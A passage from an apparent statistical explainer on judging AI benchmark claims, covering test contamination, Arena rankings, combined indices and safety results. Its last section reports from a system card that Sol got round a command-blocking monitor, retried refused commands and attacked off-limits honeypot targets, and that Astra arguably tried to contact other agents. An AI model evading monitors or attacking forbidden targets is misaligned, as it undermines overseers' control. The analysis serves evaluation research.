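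This freedom makes the test more demanding. In the previous section's example, A won 15 of the 20 items on which the models disagreed, and the exact p-value was 0.04. Betting on those 20 items would turn $1 into about $12, which is not enough to declare a win. A tester who has more items may continue, which an ordinary test would not allow.

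## Checking for test questions in the training data

A score can also be too high because the model was trained on some of the test questions or their answers. Corrections for luck, like those in the previous section, don't remove that advantage.

### Three routes to the answers

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, distinguish three routes for contamination, because each requires different evidence.

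A model may have trained on a benchmark's questions if they and their solutions were public before the developer collected its training data. This applies to SWE-bench Verified, whose issues and fixes come from public code repositories. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to check.

A model with web access can also find answers during the test. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 35 returned a page about the task in the first ten results. Seven searches led directly to the reference solution. To guard against this, Anthropic used a blocklist when it tested Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam.

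Finally, the harness can leak test material, for example by including a reference answer in a prompt. This differs from the harness effects in the third section, which change scores without leaking test material.

Yang and colleagues looked for all three routes in nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. They rated each of the 27 combinations of route and setup as open, partial, closed or unknown. None was rated closed, but that rating required complete evidence that no leak was possible, and missing records never counted as such evidence. The stronger finding is that test material had entered the harness in four of the nine setups, and three of those leaks were still present in the current version. The audit does not show how much the leaks raised any score.

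### Why more items and runs do not help

Suppose a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's items, but has memorised the answers to a random 20% of all the items. Its expected score is 20% plus 70% of the remaining 80%, or 76%. More runs, or more items with the same share memorised, would only narrow the confidence interval around 76%.

If a model's true accuracy is p and it has memorised a share c of the items, its expected score is:

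p + c(1 − p)

When two models have memorised the same share of the test questions, the gap between their scores shrinks, but the better model still leads. Suppose 20% of the questions leaked to both models, and both answer all of the leaked questions correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 76%, and a rival with a true accuracy of 72% would score 77.6%. If the questions had leaked only to the weaker model, it would lead by 76% to 72%. A leak of seven questions in 100 would be enough to put it ahead.

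Leaked questions are most likely to change a ranking when scores are close. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so one leaked task that Astra would otherwise have failed would add 0.9 points to its score, three times its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an example of a ranking that contamination may have reversed. It tested four base models, which are models before the training that turns them into assistants, on 20 benchmarks. It then recalculated each average, counting as wrong every item that the model could recite together with its answer:

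| Base model | Original average | Recited items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, falls from first place to last. But this is a worst case, since a model may be able to solve an item it can recite. ERNIE would stay in first place if it could have solved about 70% of the affected items unaided.

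Such reversals seem to be uncommon. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes a reanalysis of 47 public models by Xiao and Cheng. The reanalysis's title states that contamination "rarely reorders" leaderboards. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated cases from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the scores of the ten leading submissions. Seven of them used Claude 4 models, and their scores all fell by 8% to 11% of their original value, which is similar enough to leave most of the order intact.

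### Text overlap

The most direct way to check for test questions in the training data is to search it for long strings of words from the benchmark. Usually only the developer has the data needed to do this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on the subject, titled "Decontamination".

A search for matching text misses test questions that have been reworded or translated. Opoku and Banahene cite a 2023 study in which such questions got past this kind of search. In that study, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the questions matched far larger models.

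Outsiders can compare a model's answers with the reference solutions. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, did this for successful attempts at two kinds of task and concluded that leading models could not solve them simply by reproducing the reference code. The paper says this does not rule out memorisation. A close match would not prove memorisation, because a small bug may have only one natural fix.

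### Memory probes

A memory probe tests whether a model can produce benchmark content that it was not given. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave each base model several solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE often continued with the next questions in the test, reproducing 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, along with the reference solutions and a typo from the original. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1%.

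Exact matches like these are hard to explain unless the model saw the items in training, but the probe can miss exposure or falsely suggest it. A model may have learned an item without reciting it, so a match rate of zero does not show that a benchmark is clean. False positives are a risk on WinoGrande, where all four models had match rates of 13% to 14%, because the test is built from pairs of nearly identical sentences and seeing one makes it easy to produce the other.

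Finished assistants are harder to probe because they do not simply continue a text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated method. For each task, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal details, and a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only the task's ID number. The probe shows that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each could recall, so it is unclear whether one gained more from it than the others.

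*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested two models from the Chinese company Moonshot on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, using the older model as a baseline, and looked for references to rules that exist only in the hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included such rules on nine tasks, and the older Kimi K3's did on one. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.008 if K3's task was among the nine and 0.02 if it was not, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

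Some of those rules may have been good guesses. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and when the testers prompted K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. But textbooks give standard ranges for these voices, so the model could have guessed them. Models can guess correctly even on questions they cannot have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried a guessing probe on three frontier models and found much lower success rates on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. The probe still sometimes succeeded on the new questions, and the paper suggests that patterns in some of them may have given the answer away.

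*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving a model the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised solution will come out the same every time. This method works poorly for easy bugs, which a competent model may fix the same way each time without having seen them.

### Newly written questions

A model cannot have memorised questions written after its training ended. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of problems matched in style and difficulty to GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school maths. According to Opoku and Banahene, accuracy on the new problems dropped by up to 8% for some model families and barely changed for others.

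A drop like this can also happen if the developer trained the model on thousands of questions similar to the old ones, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls "benchmaxxing". Whether the model saw the old questions or only similar ones, the old score overstates how well it handles new problems.

The new questions may also be harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared scores on 89 DeepSWE tasks with scores on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of the same tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops could reflect familiarity with the original tasks, extra difficulty in the altered versions, or both. Kimi leads on both sets because the drops are similar.

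### Astra's drop on recent vulnerabilities

OpenAI ran a check of this kind for the Astra launch. Exposure to old software vulnerabilities might have inflated the scores on ExploitBench, so OpenAI built a test of 20 recent browser vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 (described in the first section).

| Model | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% | 61.0 |
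| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hitting fewer turn limits | 78.5% | 11.5% | 67.0 |

Chance does not explain Astra's drop. Even if OpenAI had made only one attempt per vulnerability, the Wilson interval for 39.0% would be about 21% to 60%.

But difficulty could explain much of it. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not allow the kind of attack the test requires, so a perfect score may be impossible. If only ten allow it, Astra's 39.0% would be 78% of the highest achievable score. The new set also requires attacks on official releases of Chrome, which may be harder than the average ExploitBench task.

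Sol's results help a little. If memorised attacks had helped only Astra, its score should have fallen further than Sol's, but it fell less. However, Sol may have seen the old vulnerabilities too, and because Astra scored perfectly on the old test, it is unclear how much harder that test could have been before Astra started to fail. The two rows therefore show no sign that contamination created Astra's lead, but they don't show how much it raised both scores.

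To separate the two causes, OpenAI could have security experts who haven't seen the models' results pair old and new vulnerabilities of similar difficulty. It would also have to show that the new ones are more recent than Astra's training data. Three months may not be enough, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026.

The 39.0% result is more informative about danger than the 100% result because it is hard to attribute to old attacks in the training data. Astra also found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities during the test.

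### Matched controls

Liang and colleagues asked models to name the file that needs fixing, given only a description of the bug. According to the summary in *Cross-Context Verification*, models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on tasks from other projects. The gap suggests that models had memorised parts of the benchmark, though the other projects may simply be harder to navigate. Yang and colleagues used a matched design to reexamine this well-known result.

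Yang and colleagues therefore paired each benchmark task with a control, another bug fix from the same project, of similar size and no more than a year apart. They formed 199 pairs, then dropped 98 because at least one bug description named the file and one more because both tasks concerned the same bug, which left 100. GPT-4.1 could name up to three files per task, and at least one was correct in 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls.

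The 95% interval for this 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23 points, or from about −13 to +33 after allowing for the pairs coming from only ten projects, so the result is compatible with both no memorisation and a great deal of it. The width of the narrower interval implies that the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more. Detecting a true gap of 10 points would take around 350 pairs.

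Even a significant gap could have had a cause other than contamination, because OpenAI's reviewers had selected the benchmark's tasks partly for clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to find. The gap also measures only how well models find files, so it doesn't estimate how much contamination raises the share of bugs a model fixes.

In a second probe, models had to reproduce the fix itself. The automatic scorer found matches in 3 of 168 answers. When Yang and colleagues read a sample of the answers, they found five that showed knowledge of the real fix, but the scorer had counted only one of these as a match. They drew no conclusion about memorisation from this probe.

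### Negative controls in CleanScore

CleanScore, the method that Opoku and Banahene developed, needs only a right-or-wrong score for each answer. An auditor takes a public question and writes two new versions with the same facts, numbers and answer. If the model does better on the public wording, it may have seen that wording before. But rewriting can itself make a question harder, so the observed gap has two parts:

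observed gap = effect of exposure + effect of rewriting

To estimate the second part, the auditor writes questions that have never been public and rewrites them in the same way. Exposure cannot affect the gap on these questions, so they serve as negative controls. The effect of rewriting may differ between the controls and the benchmark, so the auditor sets a limit, called the transport radius, on that difference.

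Suppose the benchmark gap is 10 points with an interval from 5 to 15, the control gap is 1 point with an interval from −7 to 9, and the radius is 2 points. The lowest plausible effect of exposure is 5 − 9 − 2 = −6 points, and the highest is 15 + 7 + 2 = 24 points. Because this sensitivity interval includes zero, the auditor cannot claim that the model benefited from exposure, even though the benchmark gap alone was significant.

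Opoku and Banahene audited five small open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test unrelated to ARC-AGI. They did not claim exposure for any of the ten combinations of model and test, but they make clear that this is weak reassurance. In simulations where the public wording gave a true advantage of 10 points, the full rule detected it in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC-Challenge, mainly because there were few control questions, 60 for maths and 40 for science.

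### Deliberately contaminated models

A positive control tests whether a method can detect contamination that is known to be there. Opoku and Banahene trained small models on 100 of the audited questions and held out another 100. Because this training also changes a model's general ability, they used difference in differences, subtracting the change on the held-out questions from the change on the trained ones.

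One model's accuracy rose from 46% to 100% on the leaked ARC-Challenge questions and from 40% to 45% on the others. The effect of the leak is the difference between these gains, 54 minus 5, or 49 points. When the same training contained no leaked questions, the difference was −1 point, so the method does not produce such effects by itself.

The audit did not detect this leak. Accuracy on the reworded questions rose by 51 points relative to the controls, slightly more than on the original wording, because the rewrites kept the answer options and the model had memorised the right one. When the options were changed too, the effect was still about 20 points, averaged over four training runs.

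The results on GSM8K were similar. Across four models, each trained four times, the leak added 25 points on the original wording and 19 on reworded versions that were not in the training data. Comparing scores on the two wordings would therefore show only 6 points of the leak's effect and miss about 76% of it, with an interval from 50% to 113%.

These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the leak was far more concentrated than a few web pages in a frontier model's training data would be, so the percentage may not apply to Astra or Claude. But the experiments show that a model can pass a test with reworded questions even when much of its score comes from a leak. New problems with new answers, as in GSM1k, are a stronger check because a memorised answer no longer helps.

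### The status of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of contamination and faulty tests, and recommended that other developers do the same. Its reviewers examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently. They judged that 82 of these (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentions.

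Those flaws make very high scores suspicious. Digital Applied reports that Anthropic still published a score of 95% for Claude Fable 5 in June. That is 25 failures in 500 problems, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones if Anthropic used the same tests. The fixes may have been in the model's training data, or it may have learned enough about these projects to infer the missing requirements. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too strict.

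Independent evidence suggests that Fable 5 solved at least some coding test problems from memory. Endor Labs, a software security company, ran the model on its own benchmark and judged that the model had cheated on 38 of 200 tasks, almost always by recalling the published fix.

Anthropic has continued to use some SWE-bench tests. According to *SWE Atlas*, it checked three of them, including Verified, for signs of memorisation by Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 held after excluding the flagged problems. This is the right kind of check for a claim of improvement over a predecessor, but publishing the adjusted scores would have let readers judge the result for themselves.

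By September, neither company featured SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's table for Astra has no SWE-bench row. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 lists sections on the Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal versions but none on Verified. With scores at 95%, the test had also become too easy to distinguish between the best models, so contamination may not be Anthropic's only reason for leaving it out.

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. It had found fewer and milder cases of recall when it probed models on that benchmark. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

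### Secret test data

The US standards agency NIST is trying to prevent contamination through its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, announced on 27 July 2026, which tests models on data that developers cannot see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that researchers can contribute unpublished datasets and learn how leading models do on them, and that developers can submit models. Participation is voluntary.

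The programme starts with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST plans to expand it in four phases and cautions that results from the first few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere. The programme cannot yet settle a claim such as "the best model for software engineering".

Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, but testing a model through the developer's servers reveals the questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on retaining the data, which would have included the private questions.

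Keeping a benchmark secret also stops outsiders from finding its mistakes. OpenAI's reviewers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified and Pro by reading the tasks and their tests. Only NIST and its contributors could do that with a sequestered dataset, so a benchmark with 30% broken tasks could stay in use for years.

Partial disclosure reduces this drawback. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a new coding benchmark, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private and publishes the rest, so readers can judge at least a sample. An organiser could also release each model's result on every question, labelled only by an anonymous number, which would allow paired tests without revealing the questions. It could also publish old questions once it has replaced them.

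Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset of the items. The maintainers of a secret benchmark could publish all of these except the hidden requirements, which could give away a task.

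## Judging rankings from human votes and combined indices

One way to avoid leaked test questions is to have users write new ones. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users enter a prompt, see two anonymous answers, and choose the better one. There is no answer key, so a model's rating depends only on how often people prefer its answers and on which models it was compared with.

### From votes to ratings

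Arena uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every language model has a rating R, and the probability that a user prefers A's answer to B's depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

| Rating gap | Chance that users prefer the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 38 points | 55.4% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
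| 400 points | 90.9% |

Software fits the ratings by searching for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. If A won 60 of 100 votes against B, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or 70 points. If B did equally well against C, the odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, so the model predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if no one voted on that pair. This assumes that preferences follow a single order, so no set of ratings can represent users who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

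### What the intervals leave out

A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If its opponents are of similar strength and have well-established ratings, the standard error of its rating after n votes is roughly 347/√n points. At 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points and the 95% interval is about ±22 points. Detecting a true 10-point gap between two models with 80% power would take about 19,000 votes for each model.

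These intervals cover only the chance error from having a limited number of votes, not the effects of who votes or which prompts they use. Arena's users are not a random sample of a company's customers, and the mix of prompts can change. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes in May 2026 from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. The prompts in these chats were longer, harder and more often about coding. The extra votes narrowed the intervals but also changed the population of prompts that the ratings describe.

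The new votes were also biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one the user had just been using. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which removes the average bias but not any part that differs from model to model.

### Private tests on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the main critique of the leaderboard and analyses data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could publish the best result and withhold the rest. Choosing the best result inflates the score, as it does with effort settings. For 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, the inflation averages about 22 points.

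Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, so it is noise, but a developer could have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, which probably reflects a real difference in how much users like each version.

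In its published response, Arena argued that the paper exaggerated the effect. One of the paper's simulations showed a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but its size depended on how much the variants differed, which the researchers had chosen. The paper also gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants and does not explain the discrepancy. Arena's estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. For 50 identical models, the formula above gives 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

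New votes do not remove the advantage of choosing a variant that users really prefer. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But customers may not get the variant that wins votes. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference.

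The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data. In their experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show that the model would gain as much in human votes. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

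Arena has since changed some of its rules. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The rule it introduced in September 2025 covers every model tested anonymously before release, but requires only "enough fresh votes". Arena now also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had recommended this after finding that 205 models had quietly stopped appearing, while the official list contained 47.

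Developers may still test several variants privately, and only they receive the results. The policy does not specify whether votes cast before release still count. If they do, a 22-point advantage due to chance in 1,000 early votes would shrink to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes.

### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ratings. The recalculation confirms every reversal the method reports, but the method may miss others.

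| Data | Removals that change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes made it swap places in the ranking with another version of GPT-4. Deleting one such upset changes the rating of a model with 5,000 votes by less than 0.2 points, so the two versions were evidently almost tied. A confidence interval for the gap between them would also have shown this.

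Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. That may help, but the gap between the leaders also affects robustness, and MT-bench compared only six models. The basketball results are also sensitive, even though they don't depend on anyone's opinion of an answer. In some arenas, a model lost its sole first place when a few votes were removed, even in rankings based on confidence intervals.

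### How a combined index is built

A combined index averages several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which weights knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities at 25% each. Within these categories, nine tests have weights of 5% to 15%.

The weights in a combined index are a judgment about which abilities matter, and changing them can change the winner. Suppose two models tie overall, and one leads by 12 points on Terminal-Bench Science, which has a weight of 15%. If that weight fell to 5% and the other weights grew in proportion, the same model would trail by 1.4 points overall.

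The scale of each component also affects how much it changes the index. AA-Briefcase, a knowledge-work test, produces an Elo rating, which the company converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A 100-point Elo lead adds only 0.75 points to the index. The company freezes a model's rating when it adds the model, so later comparisons do not change the model's index score.

If errors on different components are independent, the standard error of the total is:

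SE(total) = √(sum of (weight × SE of component)²)

The next table assumes one attempt per item and a 50% success rate, which gives the largest possible error for independent items. For AA-Briefcase, it assumes an interval of ±25 Elo points, as on the 3D-scene leaderboard in the second section.

| Component | Weight | Items | Weight × SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 15% | 70 | 0.90 points |
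| CritPt, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 0.79 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 0.62 |
| Other five combined | 50% | 4,848 | 0.36 |
| Total | 100% | 5,156 | 1.5 |

The first four tests contain 6% of the items but produce about 95% of the variance, so adding questions to the large knowledge tests would barely improve the total's precision. Artificial Analysis runs each item in the first four tests three or five times, so the true standard error is probably somewhat below 1.5 points. Bias in any test also shifts the total in proportion to that test's weight.

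Epoch AI publishes lower and upper confidence limits for each model on its own combined index. By contrast, the August announcement of version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, by Artificial Analysis (2026), gives scores without intervals. So does OpenAI's launch table for Astra, which uses that version:

| Model | Intelligence Index v4.1.1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 |
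| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.7 |

OpenAI opens the announcement by calling Astra the world's most intelligent model, but Astra is fourth of six on the index shown on the same page. Astra leads every model listed on several other tests, including FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that these are better measures of intelligence. But OpenAI does not explain in the announcement what "most intelligent" means or why those tests should count for more than the index.

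### Which models could be first

Whether Astra's fourth place could be due to chance is a question about ranks, and economists have developed a method for it. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, calculate a confidence set, which is the range of ranks that are compatible with the data. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, provide software for it. The basic version has four steps:

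1. Calculate the standard error of the gap between every pair of models.
2. Choose a multiplier that makes the intervals for all the gaps correct at once in 95% of repetitions. The software finds it by simulating random errors.
3. For each model, count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse.
4. The best possible rank is one more than the number that are better. The worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are worse.

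Suppose that each of the top five models' scores in OpenAI's row has a standard error of 1.5 points, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5 because both took the same tests. The standard error of the gap between any two scores is then also 1.5 points. The multiplier for five models is 2.73, so a gap must exceed 4.1 points to be significant.

| Model | Score | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Possible ranks |
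|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 1 | 0 | 2 to 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 1 | 0 | 2 to 5 |

Any of the three Claude models could be first, but Astra could be second at best. Including Gemini 3.8 Flash raises the required gap to 4.3 points, which still excludes Astra from first place. This exclusion holds only if the correlation between the errors is above about 0.4. If the errors were unrelated, a gap would have to exceed 5.8 points, and any of the five models could be first.

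Ranks in the middle of a large league table can be very uncertain. In a 2018 comparison of 37 countries' maths scores, Chetverikov and colleagues found that 12 countries could have been in the top five. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 7th to 23rd.

Arena publishes a simpler "rank spread". According to its announcement of the ranking method, one model counts as better than another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. This rule ignores any correlation between the two ratings, so it can miss real differences. It also does not adjust for the number of models. If the ratings are independent and have equal standard errors, the chance of finding any false difference stays below 5% for up to five models, but not for six or more, and Arena ranks far more than six.

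### Can rankings be stable when scores are not?

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He explains that they have still driven progress partly because rankings are often stable even when scores are not. The standard example is ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. When researchers built a new test set in 2019 by following the original procedure, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. A harder test lowers every score, but the ranking stays the same if all the models lose about the same amount.

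The August update to the Intelligence Index fits this pattern. Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that graded three of its tests and updated a fourth. Most scores moved by less than a point and the same models stayed at the top, but the score for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 moved by 2.7 points, the largest change. A change of that size in one model's score could reverse the order of any two neighbours in OpenAI's row.

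Chance alone can also reverse close models. The table assumes two equivalent tests and a standard error of 1.5 points for the gap on each:

| True gap | Chance that the same model leads on both tests |
|---|---|
| 4.5 points (as between Fable 5.1 and Astra) | 99.7% |
| 2.6 points (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5) | 92% |
| 0.9 points (Fable 5 and Astra) | 60% |
| 0.3 points (Astra and Sol) | 51% |

Hardt's argument therefore works well for models that are far apart, such as those from different years, but poorly for closely ranked models at the top of a launch table. A second test would confirm the order of Astra and Sol about half the time.

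Even a large gap can disappear when the test measures something different. Six days after OpenAI published its table, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 points, erasing a 4.5-point lead. Fable 5.1's score had dropped by almost 13 points in that time, so the index must have changed. A new version of a combined index can test different skills or weight them differently, whereas the new ImageNet photographs tested the same skill as the old ones.

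Rankings also change if only some developers have trained their models for a particular test. Hardt and his collaborators propose giving every model the same practice material before testing it, which makes rankings on different benchmarks agree more closely. Outsiders can do this with models whose weights are public, but for Astra or Claude they would need the developer's help.

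## Judging claims that a model is safe or no worse than before

A small or noisy test makes it harder for a developer to claim that its model beats a rival but easier to claim that the model is safe, because "no significant increase in risk" is the likely result of a weak test whether or not the risk has grown.

The fewer conversations a developer tests, the more likely it is to find no significant increase in harmful behavior, even when there is one. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of test conversations and its successor does so in 4%. With 200 conversations per model, a significance test would miss this doubling about four times in five. With 2,000, it would miss it less than one time in twenty.

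The Astra system card also covers two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI describes their regressions on extremism, sexual content involving minors and self-harm as not statistically significant. As with Astra's regression on hateful content (see the first section), it is more useful to ask how bad the models could be, given these results.

### The rule of three

The simplest safety result is a test in which nothing went wrong. If a model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

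(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound | Failures this would allow in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

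The bound rises quickly when failures appear. One failure raises it to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. (These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval for zero failures ends at about 3.7/n.)

In late September, OpenAI added results to the card for dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra. One test used misleading notifications to push the agents towards inappropriate actions, and the card gives a misalignment rate of 0.00% across 151 tasks. That is too few tasks to justify two decimal places, since the true rate on similar tasks could be as high as 2%.

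### Two zeros in the Astra table

On an internal circumvention benchmark, OpenAI reports 0.00% for Astra and 0.29% for Sol. Neither the announcement's table nor the text of the system card gives the number of trials, and the meaning of the result depends on it:

| | If Sol failed once | If Sol failed ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 1 in 345 | 10 in 3,450 |
| Astra | 0 in 345 | 0 in 3,450 |
| Upper bound for Astra | 0.87% | 0.087% |
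| Exact p-value | 1.0 | 0.002 |

In the first case the results don't distinguish the two models, and Astra's true rate could be three times the rate observed for Sol. In the second, Astra is almost certainly better. When one model has no failures, the difference is significant only if the other has at least six, which at a failure rate of 0.29% takes about 2,100 trials per model. A rate that rounds to 0.29% shows only that there were at least 339 trials, because one failure in fewer trials would round to 0.30% or more.

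The system card contains better evidence on the same question. The 0.29% seems to come from a test of Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands. According to OpenAI, Sol exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review in 0.3% of runs at maximum effort, but it tried to get around a refusal in 5%, usually by retrying a similar command. Astra did neither in any run. Even with only 345 runs, Sol's 5% would be about 17 failures against none for Astra, and the p-value would be below 0.0001. So Astra is very probably better than Sol at accepting a refusal, although the evidence comes mostly from mild failures that the announcement's table leaves out.

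The other zero, from the honeypot test, needs much less data to support it. In this test, models face extremely hard hacking tasks with an easier, off-limits target nearby. OpenAI reports that Sol attacked the off-limits target in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none. With a difference this large, 15 runs of each model would have about an 80% chance of giving a significant result.

Fifteen runs without a failure would leave an upper bound of 18% on Astra's failure rate. Showing that a model beats a predecessor that fails half the time takes far less evidence than showing that it rarely fails. OpenAI evidently ran more than 15, because it reports in the card that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test, and a rate that low requires at least 400 runs. If those runs were independent, the upper bound for Astra is about 0.75% or lower.

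Sol's rate is 55.4% in the main part of the card and 59.6% on a slightly revised test later in September. Neither figure changes the comparison with Astra. OpenAI cautions that the test has only two planted targets, so the result provides limited evidence about other tasks.

### Many runs in few situations

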